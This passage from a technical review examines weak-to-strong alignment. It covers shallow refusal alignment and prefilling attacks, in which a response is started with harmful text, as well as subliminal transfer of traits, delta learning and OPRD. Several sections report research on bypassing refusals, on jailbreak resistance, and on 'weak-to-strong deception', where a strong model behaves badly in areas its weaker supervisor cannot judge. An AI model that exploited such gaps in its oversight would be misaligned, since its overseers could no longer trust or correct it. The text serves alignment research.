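Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions from a safety benchmark and used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate a harmful answer to each. They fed these answers to the unaligned and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions at every position. For both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

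The aligned models also began nearly all their refusals with the same few words. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions. Such an opening prevents most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had evidently taught both models how a refusal continues, so alignment only had to make the opening likely.

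Neither of the usual training stages extends alignment beyond the opening of a response. In supervised fine-tuning, people rarely write example answers that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that need correcting.

When a model's alignment is shallow, its safety depends on how its response begins. Llama 2 7B Chat almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote the whole response itself, but it did so in 42% to 57% of cases when the response was started for it with some harmful text. Shallow alignment may also explain why a little more fine-tuning, sometimes even on harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals.

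To deepen the alignment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour. After this training, the model diverged more from the pretrained model at later positions than it had before, and the rate of harmful answers after a harmful opening fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, against an older OpenAI model, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

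They also tried protecting the first five tokens of each response during later fine-tuning, by penalizing changes to them much more than changes to the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. If protecting five tokens preserves most of the refusals, most of the safety behaviour must have depended on those tokens.

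### Evidence that the change can go deeper

A divergence averages over all possible next tokens, whereas an implicit reward depends on the tokens that actually appear. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured how training changed the log-probability of actual tokens. They used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to train versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B without safety guardrails, then examined 200 unsafe responses up to position 128. By this measure, the alignment wasn't shallow, because ordinary DPO had lowered the log-probability of tokens at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 3.3, which corresponds to making a token about 27 times less likely.

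The training method is a likely reason for the difference. DPO trains on complete unsafe responses and can lower their probability at every position, while reinforcement learning rarely trains on harmful text once the model has learned to refuse. But when the response began with harmful text, the DPO models gave harmful answers in 34% to 60% of cases. Training may have made particular harmful wordings unlikely while others replaced them, so a strongly negative shift on harmful tokens doesn't guarantee that a model will recover.

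Kumar and colleagues' own method trains on easy pairs before harder ones, in three stages, and updates DPO's reference model between stages. It raised the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, and lowered the rate of harmful answers after a harmful opening to between 15% and 29%. The total reduction over all positions also rose about threefold, so the later tokens' share of it didn't grow. The change became stronger throughout the response rather than deeper, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as deeper alignment. In a reward, tripling every term has the same effect as tripling k.

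*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations, when read at an inserted marker for the start of the assistant's turn, distinguish harmful from harmless text more clearly as a response goes on. Information about harm can therefore exist deep in a response without appearing in the next-token probabilities. The shift Δ uses only those probabilities, so it can't transmit this information.

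### What a shallow shift would teach the large model

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the formulas imply for training on Δ. Suppose alignment raised the log-probability of the first 5 tokens of a 200-token refusal by 2 each, and that of the other 195 by 0.005 each. Then Δ is 10 + 0.975 = 10.975, and the first 5 tokens account for 91% of it.

A harmful response of the same length might have shifts of the same size but negative, for a total of −10.975. It ranks far below the refusal, so the large model learns to refuse. But if the large model does begin to comply, only the remaining −0.975 counts against going on. Under the target P*, the probability of the rest of a response, given an opening of m tokens, is

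P*(rest | x, opening) ∝ P₀(rest | x, opening) · exp(k · (δₘ₊₁ + … + δₙ))

The opening's shift is the same for every continuation, so it cancels. Suppose that before training, the large model follows a compliant opening with the harmful answer 95% of the time and turns back to a refusal 5% of the time, and that the shift for turning back is zero. The table shows how often it would give the harmful answer after training.

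| Strength | Whole-response target P* | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 88% | 95.0% |
| k = 10 | 0.1% | 94.8% |

The last column applies to methods that credit each token only with its own δ, such as Direct-OPD. Under these methods, the penalty for the decision to go on is only 0.005, because the penalties on later tokens don't count toward it.

A high strength appears to solve the problem for the whole-response target, but only if the small late terms reliably have the right sign. If each term contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of 195 independent errors would have a standard deviation of 1.4. The late part of a harmful response would then have a positive shift about a quarter of the time. Raising k wouldn't change that proportion, because it multiplies the errors as well as the signal.

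WSPO's loss causes a further problem at high strength. At k = 10, the target is a 109.75 increase in the refusal's log-probability. If the large model initially gives the refusal's opening a probability of 5%, the opening can contribute at most 3. Training would have to make up the rest by raising the log-probability of the other 195 tokens by about 0.55 each, in effect teaching the exact wording of that refusal. The log-probability of a harmful response, by contrast, can fall without limit. Training can therefore satisfy a loss on the whole response by lowering only the probability of its opening, which leaves the harmful continuation as likely as before once that opening is given.

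Length normalization changes which responses matter most, though the opening's share stays at 91%. Zhu and colleagues divide each response's squared error by its length. For a bare five-token refusal with a shift of 10, the error term starts at 100/5 = 20, compared with 120/200 = 0.6 for the 200-token refusal, so short refusals would dominate training. Dividing Δ itself by length would also favour short refusals, with a reward of 2 for the five-token refusal and 0.055 for the 200-token one.

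On-policy sampling helps only while the large model writes harmful responses. Once it opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, a batch of 256 responses contains a harmful opening about once every four steps. The model then stops learning about later positions, for the same reason as in the reinforcement learning that Qi and colleagues describe. Starting some responses with harmful text would supply the missing cases, but a pair of small models with shallow alignment would still give the later tokens in those responses rewards close to zero.

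### What the experiments tested

The training experiments in the earlier sections didn't test these predictions. None of them used a small pair known to be shallowly aligned and then examined how the large model continued a harmful opening. Zhu and colleagues say they didn't consider safety when designing the WSPO loss. The closest they came to testing safety was the HH-RLHF comparison, in which they asked the judge which response minimized harm and was also appropriate. The judge gave a single verdict on both criteria, so WSPO's win rate doesn't show how often the model complied with harmful requests.

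Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on rejected responses, which they say may include toxic content, but measured only chat quality. The model's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 34.4% to 40.3%, with Qwen2.5-72B as judge.

### Traits that pass through scores

The shift can also contain preferences that nobody meant to teach. Some are easy to notice, such as the length bias discussed in the next section, but others are not visible in the text. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's number sequences acquires that model's traits, such as a favourite animal, although the numbers have no apparent connection with animals. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether scores alone can transmit such a trait.

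Kim and Choi trained two student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, to write lists of invented words or numbers, with rules that excluded the names of the animals under test. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had been instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by the list's log-probability under the judge model. For 80 steps, reinforcement learning favoured the higher-scoring lists in each group of eight. A second run from the same starting point used a judge that preferred a different animal. Kim and Choi then compared how much each run changed the student's probability of naming each animal when asked about its preferences.

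They tested 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because too many of the student's lists broke the rules. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a false-discovery rate of 5%, always in the judge's direction. The effects were small. In these 17, the probability of naming one animal relative to the other differed between the two students by about 2% to 18%. The students' sampled answers barely changed, and none of the changes remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

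To check whether the judges' different preferences caused the effect, Kim and Choi gave both students in a pair the average of the two judges' scores. The transfer disappeared in both combinations where they tried this, although the students changed as much overall.

In another of their controls, the judge was the student's starting model with an added instruction about its favourite animal, and the reward was the judge's log-probability minus the starting model's. This reward is a log-probability shift like Δ, with the instructed model as p₁ and the uninstructed one as p₀. The student still picked up the trait, though the researchers tried this in only one combination. Subtracting p₀'s log-probability therefore doesn't necessarily filter out a trait that only p₁ has.

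Preference labels can also transmit a judge's traits to a student. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) studied this with Qwen 2.5 7B as both judge and student, and Kim and Choi cite it as evidence that this happens when the judge labels the student's own responses.

Whether a trait transfers seems to depend on how well the two models match. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination when the judge came from the other model family. They also found none when they retested eight successful combinations with 8B judges from each family. The trait still affected these judges' scores, but the scores favoured different lists from those that would have passed the trait to the student. This is somewhat reassuring for weak-to-strong training, where the small pair and the large model always differ in size. But no student had more than 1.7 billion parameters, so the experiments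 don't cover a small judge with a much larger student.

Other evidence shows that a shift can carry a trait between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method called logit-linear selection, which scores each preference pair by

[log p(y⁺|x, s) − log p(y⁻|x, s)] − [log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)]

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other, and s is an instruction that gives the model a trait. If the instructed model is p₁ and the uninstructed one is p₀, this score is Δ(x, y⁺) − Δ(x, y⁻). DPO training on the data chosen this way strengthened the trait in every student model tested, and the effect carried over to models other than the one that scored the pairs. The method deliberately looks for data that carry the trait, however, so it shows what a shift can transmit, not what one usually does.

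After testing a harmless preference for a favourite animal, Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They tested 12 combinations, with 40 pairs of runs in each. By the end of training, six combinations showed statistically significant transfer, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The students' choices, as implied by their answer probabilities, shifted by at most one percentage point.

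### Checks on the small pair

Before training the large model, a developer can check how deep the small pair's alignment goes by plotting the average δ at each position, as Kumar and colleagues did with 200 responses. The developer should plot refusals, harmful answers and ordinary answers separately, because the depth of alignment can differ between them.

The profile isn't enough by itself, because Kumar and colleagues' ordinary DPO models had large shifts at later positions but often failed to recover from a harmful opening. A more direct check compares two continuations of the same harmful opening, one that continues the harmful response and one that switches to a refusal. The developer counts how often the refusal has the larger shift after the opening, the comparison that matters for P*. For methods that credit each token separately, the shift at the refusal's first token matters most.

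If the small pair fails this check, the developer can train the small model on refusals that follow harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues did. Suppose this raises the small model's chance of turning back from 1% to 50%. The ratio p₁/p₀ is then 50 for turning back and about 0.51 for going on. At k = 1, these ratios would raise the large model's chance of turning back in the earlier example from 5% to 84%, even when applied one token at a time. The main change now occurs where the model either turns back or goes on, instead of being spread over the tokens that follow. To transfer only this improvement, the developer can use the small model from just before the extra training as p₀.

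Giving this training to the large model directly is worth considering for two reasons. First, it takes little data. Qi and colleagues needed only 256 harmful instructions along with ordinary ones. Second, the benefit of better safety training in a small model may not predict its benefit in a larger one. Compared with ordinary DPO on Qwen3 models, Kumar and colleagues' method reduced harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion, with one training run per size. Ordinary DPO already worked well on the smallest model, so there was little left to improve.

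Developers can also look for unintended traits before training. Kim and Choi take responses from the untrained student and check whether judges with different traits disagree about them more than judges with the same trait do. They then estimate whether reinforcing the responses that judges with a trait favour would move the student towards that trait. In the experiment with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three combinations with the weakest match on this second measure showed no transfer. The other nine began moving in the predicted direction, although two later reversed.

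A developer using this procedure on a small pair would need a comparison pair without the trait, and could test only for traits that someone had named. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also presents an auditing method, SALVE, which detected the traits hidden in its selected preference data.

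## Whether the small model's competence limits the large one

A small model can be aligned in every part of a response and still have far less knowledge than the large model it helps to train. In ordinary distillation this limits the large model, because the loss is lowest when the large model copies its teacher. Training on Δ has no such built-in limit, because the target P* keeps the large model's own probabilities as a factor. The small pair could still limit the large model in practice if it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones at the large model's level.

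### The case on each side

Suppose a question has one correct answer and one popular wrong answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer in three situations, with the target at k = 1.

| Effect of alignment on the small model | Small model before | Small model after | Large model before | Large model's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 10% | 20% | 60% | 77% |
| No change | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
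| Slightly worse | 10% | 5% | 60% | 42% |

In the first row, the aligned small model is right only 20% of the time. Imitating it would pull the large model down to that level, but applying its shift raises the large model to 77%. The subtraction removes whatever held the small model back both before and after alignment, leaving a direction of improvement that the large model can follow using its own ability. Hayase and colleagues' steered Llama model, for example, solved many more school mathematics problems than either the large model or the small aligned one could alone. Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles also showed that a log-ratio can identify solutions that the model it is computed from can't generate. A small model's shift may even be the better one to use, since a 7B model in Zhu and colleagues' control gained more from the shift of a 1.5B pair than from its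 own.

The other two rows show how the small model's competence can limit the large one. If neither checkpoint of the small model understands a problem, alignment won't systematically favour the correct answer, and Δ reflects style or chance. If alignment strengthened a misconception, the large model inherits the change even though it originally favoured the correct answer. A higher strength makes this worse, and at k = 3 the target in the last row falls to 14%. A small model is also least likely to understand the problems on which a large model most needs help.

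The gains may also not be new abilities. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the distilled model gave correct answers more often but solved no new problems. If transfer with Δ works in the same way, it draws out what the large model could already do. That would limit the method, but not necessarily to the small model's competence, because a large model's hidden abilities may go well beyond anything the small model can do.

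One experiment could settle both questions. Researchers would sort hard problems by whether the aligned small model ever solves them in, say, 1,024 attempts, then measure the large model on each group before and after training on Δ. If the large model improved only on problems the small model can solve, the small model's competence would limit it. If it also improved on the others, researchers could check whether it had solved any of those in many attempts before training. Solving problems it had never solved before would be evidence of new ability, while solving the rest more often would be evidence of elicitation. The experiment would also need a control pair trained on something unrelated, in case the large model improved just by writing longer answers. Feng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues report averages over whole benchmarks, which mix the two groups of problems.

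### Preference pairs from two weak models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related idea, that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak model's responses to those of an even weaker one. They hypothesized that in some natural preference pairs, the preferred response is no better than what the model already writes, so fine-tuning on it doesn't help, but preference training on the pair teaches the model to write better responses than the preferred one.

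Such training uses text instead of log-probabilities, but in the ideal case it has the same target. Suppose a better model p_c writes all the preferred responses and a worse model p_r writes all the rejected ones, both by random sampling. Given two responses, the odds that the first is the preferred one are

[p_c(y₁|x) · p_r(y₂|x)] / [p_c(y₂|x) · p_r(y₁|x)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of log p_c − log p_r, so with unlimited data, DPO would lead to P₀ · (p_c/p_r)^k, where k = 1/β. This is the target of the weak-to-strong methods with p₁ replaced by p_c and p₀ by p_r. In practice, each prompt has only one pair, so training only samples this reward.

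In a first test, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with fine-tuning on the preferred responses, but rose to 64.5 with DPO on the preference pairs.

An artificial test shows how far a model can move past its examples. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 bold section headings per response on average. After fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO training to prefer three headings to two, it used 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The model had learned to use more headings, but nothing in the data indicated when to stop. This supports the idea that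 a low level in the training examples doesn't limit the model, but it also shows that extrapolation can push a trait that is good only in moderation too far.

The main experiment started from the Tülu 3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning. Its developers' preference data used responses from much larger models, and having GPT-4o judge them cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family, without judging any of the pairs. The table gives scores after DPO, and the average covers eleven benchmarks.

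| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu's average | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

The best weak pairs matched the expensive data, but they aren't weak at everything. The Qwen 3B model solved 63.1% of the MATH competition problems, while the Tülu model solved only 31.2% before DPO, so Tülu's gain to 42.6% on that benchmark is ordinary learning from a better model. The second row is the clearest evidence that a weaker model can help a stronger one, because the 1.5B Qwen model was more than 11 points worse than Tülu on average and still improved it. But it too was better at MATH, which accounts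 for almost 40% of the total improvement. The average gain over the other ten benchmarks was about 1.4 points.

Geng and colleagues repeated the training with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, to see what makes a pair useful. GPT-4o rated each model's responses on a scale of 1 to 5. Training worked better the more the two models' ratings differed, until the results levelled off at a difference of about 0.55. The quality of the preferred responses mattered less, and once they came from a model about as good as Tülu, better ones added little. Preferred responses from the 1.5B model gave a smaller gain than expected from the difference in ratings, so competence mattered when the preferred model was much weaker than Tülu.

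Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from a very capable model, and the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own. They leave open which properties of the difference between preferred and rejected responses, apart from its size, make it useful.

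The larger model in a pair isn't always the safer one. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted 57.6% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, while the 1.5B model resisted 71.1%. Training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's lowered its resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%, although it refused plain harmful requests as often as before. Geng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the preferred responses came from the less resistant model. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama pair also lowered Tülu's resistance, to 82.0%, even though the preferred 3B model resisted 80.5% of jailbreaks and the 1B model 74.4%. The original Tülu data lowered it to 79.1%. All the runs used the same prompts, which may not have exposed useful differences in safety.

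### When the difference points the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a very simple kind of model. Each model is a vector θ that labels an input x as 1 if θ · x is positive and 0 otherwise. The vector θ* always gives the true label. If the inputs are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and θ*. An angle of 90° gives 50% accuracy, and 36° gives 80%.

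The student learns to prefer the label of a better teacher, θ_c, to that of a worse teacher, θ_r. On average, every training step moves it in the same direction:

v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

Let s, a and b be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with θ*. The part of a vector perpendicular to θ* represents its errors. Moving along v improves the student at first if

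(a − b)(1 − s²) − s · (student's error part · error part of v) > 0

The left-hand term is the useful signal, and it depends on the difference between the teachers, not on how good either one is. The right-hand term measures whether v makes the student's existing mistakes worse. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so this term is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

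The condition guarantees an improvement without saying how large it is. One can work out the best accuracy that the student reaches anywhere along v, still with teachers at 70% and 60%:

| Errors of the two teachers | Student's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other and to the student's | 80.2% |
| In the same direction as each other, unrelated to the student's | 87.4% |
| Better teacher errs in the student's direction, worse teacher's errors unrelated | 80.0%, since any training hurts |

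With unrelated teachers, the student gains only 0.2 points, and if training continued indefinitely its accuracy would fall to 57%, below both teachers. With teachers that err in the same direction, most of their errors cancel in the subtraction and the student gains more than 7 points. A small model's checkpoints from before and after alignment probably share most of their errors, many more than two separately trained models would, which is a good reason to build the reward from two checkpoints of one model. The last row corresponds to a mistake that alignment introduced into the small model and that the large model already makes. Models from one family, trained on similar data, could well share such mistakes, unlike the random teachers in the proof.

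### Misbehaviour where the supervisor is ignorant

An average improvement can hide failures in areas outside the weak model's knowledge. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) looks for such failures in the older form of weak-to-strong training, in which the strong model learns from a weak model's labels. The paper uses the term "weak-to-strong deception" for a pattern in which the strong model behaves well in areas within the weak model's knowledge and badly outside them.

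Yang and colleagues first trained a weak model to recognize the more harmless of two responses, using 4,000 correctly labelled pairs. The weak model then labelled another 4,000 pairs to train a strong model. The models ranged from GPT-2 to OPT 6.7B, and later to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. To push the strong model away from harmlessness, they gave it a conflicting goal in one of two ways. In the explicit conflict, whenever the strong model already favoured the harmful response, the loss rewarded it for favouring that response more strongly. In the implicit conflict, the strong model also trained on 4,000 pairs about helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

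The strong model gets some test pairs right without a conflicting goal but wrong with one. The deception score is the share of these pairs for which a strong model knows the answer and the weak model doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives that answer a confidence of at least 75%.

When the models served as reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between the two models widened. The same pattern appeared in preference training, where the strong model was trained only on which response the weak model preferred, not on how confident the weak model was. Having the weak model supervise an intermediate model, which then supervised the strong one, lowered the scores somewhat, but training only on labels that were correct and confident did not.

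A positive score doesn't by itself show that the strong model targets its supervisor's blind spots. If 30% of the test pairs fall in those blind spots, random losses would give a score of 0.3. Yang and colleagues address this by showing, for one weak model, that the score grew faster than the share of pairs in the blind spots as the strong model became more capable, especially in the explicit conflict setting. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive. They acknowledge that they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels when there is no conflicting goal.

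The conflict results also have a more ordinary explanation. A weak model gives uncertain labels where it knows little, and uncertain labels constrain the strong model less. Suppose the weak model gives the harmless response a probability of 95% in a familiar case and 55% in an unfamiliar one, and a conflicting goal lowers the log-odds of both by 1. The strong model then gives the harmless response 87% in the familiar case and 31% in the unfamiliar one, so it chooses correctly only in the familiar case. This can happen even if the strong model knows nothing about its supervisor, but the outcome is just as bad for a supervisor who can't see the errors.

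Something similar could happen with Δ, although these experiments used labels rather than log-probability shifts. Where the small pair lacks the relevant knowledge, Δ is close to zero, so the target leaves the large model's behaviour unchanged. If developers also train for another goal, the small pair's reward doesn't counteract it in those cases. The KL penalty does, but it favours the large model's original behaviour whether that was good or bad.

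### Using the shift only to speed up training

One way around the competence problem is to let something else decide which answers are right. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* introduced on-policy reverse distillation (OPRD) in September 2026 to use the shift as a guide rather than a target. A program checks the large model's answers, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the small pair only changes the size of some updates.

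At each position in a response, reinforcement learning produces a gradient g, a list that gives the desired change in the score of every possible next token. It depends on the token that the model chose and on how much better the finished response did than others to the same prompt. OPRD then takes three steps:

1. It computes the small pair's log-ratio δ for every possible next token, subtracts the average, and scales the resulting list to length 1. Call this direction d.
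2. It calculates d · g, which measures how far the large model's own gradient lies along d.
3. It enlarges that part of the gradient and leaves the rest alone:

g̃ = g + λ (d · g) d

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model chose the second one in a successful response. The gradient g is (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). If the centred log-ratios are −0.2, 0.4 and −0.2, then d is about (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) and d · g is 0.86. With λ = 0.5, the usual setting, the new gradient is (−0.675, 1.05, −0.375), so the second token's score rises faster than it would without the small pair.

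Because d appears twice in the formula, a small pair that had moved in exactly the opposite direction would give the same new gradient. The small pair therefore supplies an axis along which training should go faster, and the checked answers determine the direction along it. The sign of d matters only during an early phase of 30 to 75 updates, when OPRD enlarges the gradient fully if the gradient agrees with d and raises λ gradually from zero if it disagrees.

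The new gradient is zero only if the old one is, so the small pair affects how fast the model learns but not where learning would stop. The paper proves this for the token scores of a fixed response and notes that it may not hold for the network's parameters. It can fail there because many tokens share the same parameters. If two tokens contribute +1 and −1 to a parameter's gradient, they cancel and the parameter stays the same, but if the +1 is scaled up to +1.5, they no longer cancel and the parameter changes.

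The guarantee covers any nonnegative λ, but an experiment in the paper shows that it ensures little in practice. One version it covers enlarges the gradient only where the gradient disagrees with the small pair, and this drove accuracy almost to zero. The reverse version, which enlarged the gradient only where the two agreed, improved quickly and then declined as responses grew towards the length limit.

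In the main tests, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning guided a larger one from the same family, usually a 4B Qwen3 model guiding an 8B one. With the full schedule, OPRD reached the small model's level in 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO, the algorithm it builds on. Each update took 11.9% longer because both small checkpoints had to process the responses. OPRD therefore saved about 25% to 63% of the training time, not counting the small model's own training.

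The paper also compares OPRD with other weak-to-strong methods on competition mathematics, puzzles about who is lying, and puzzles about editing strings. The S2L-PO method mixes the small model's responses into the early training batches. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five checkpoints during training, so the scores reflect how fast a method learns as well as how good its final result is.

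| Training of the 8B model | Checks answers | AIME 2024 | Knights and Knaves | String Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| GRPO | yes | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
| OPD | no | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 |
| Direct-OPD | no | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 |
| W2S-OPD | no | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 |
| S2L-PO | yes | 60.5 | 63.4 | 38.7 |
| OPRD | yes | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 |
| Small aligned model, for comparison | – | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 |

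W2S-OPD improved quickly and then levelled off near the small model's accuracy, while OPRD kept improving. W2S-OPD was bound to level off somewhere because it trains towards a fixed target, but the level it reached suggests that the small model's competence matters when Δ is the only source of judgement. Direct-OPD did even worse, although in Feng and colleagues' tests it had improved two models that already outscored their small teacher. The comparison used the settings from the original papers, and W2S-OPD and Direct-OPD are both sensitive to the strength of the shift, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Each method also had only one training run. The researchers chose small teachers that scored higher than the untrained 8B model, so the teachers were weak only in the sense of being small.

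When answers were checked, a small model that solved only 29.0% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles was enough to guide the 8B model to about 88%. The large model generally learned faster with later checkpoints of the small model, so the small model's competence affected speed. The small pair's influence also faded on its own during training as the large model's gradient became less aligned with d.

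### Removing a length bias by changing the reference

The small pair can still lead training to a worse result. On Color Cube, a puzzle about rotating a cube, the first 30 steps of reinforcement learning made the 4B model's responses much shorter. Much of the shift from the original checkpoint to the final one was therefore a preference for short responses. When OPRD used this shift to train the 8B model, the model quickly shortened its responses and improved early, but then plateaued at 52.5%, below plain GRPO.

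The researchers then replaced p₀ with the checkpoint from step 30, by which point the responses had become short. The new shift left out most of the change in length, along with some of the early progress. With this reference, the 8B model reached 89.5%. On another puzzle, Binary Matrix, moving the reference from the start to step 45 raised the result from 81.5% to 96.0%.

The remedy should help other methods that train on Δ, since it needs only a saved checkpoint and a record of average response lengths. But changing p₀ alters the whole shift, so these runs don't prove that length alone caused the plateau. They still show that a small pair can lower a large model's score by more than 30 points, even though the pair never sets the target.

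### The need for checkable answers

OPRD has no learning signal to amplify when the large model gets no usable feedback. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, most of a 1.7B base model's responses were invalid, so whole groups received the same reward and the gradient vanished. OPRD stayed below 20%, while ordinary distillation from an 8B teacher, which doesn't need checked answers, reached 40.5%.

The need for a checker is a more general restriction, because a program can check a numerical answer or run code but can't test for most goals of alignment, such as honesty, tact or good judgement about a risky request. A developer could replace the checker with a reward model, but its errors would then determine what the large model learns. The small pair's judgement matters most for these goals, and it is also hardest to verify for them.
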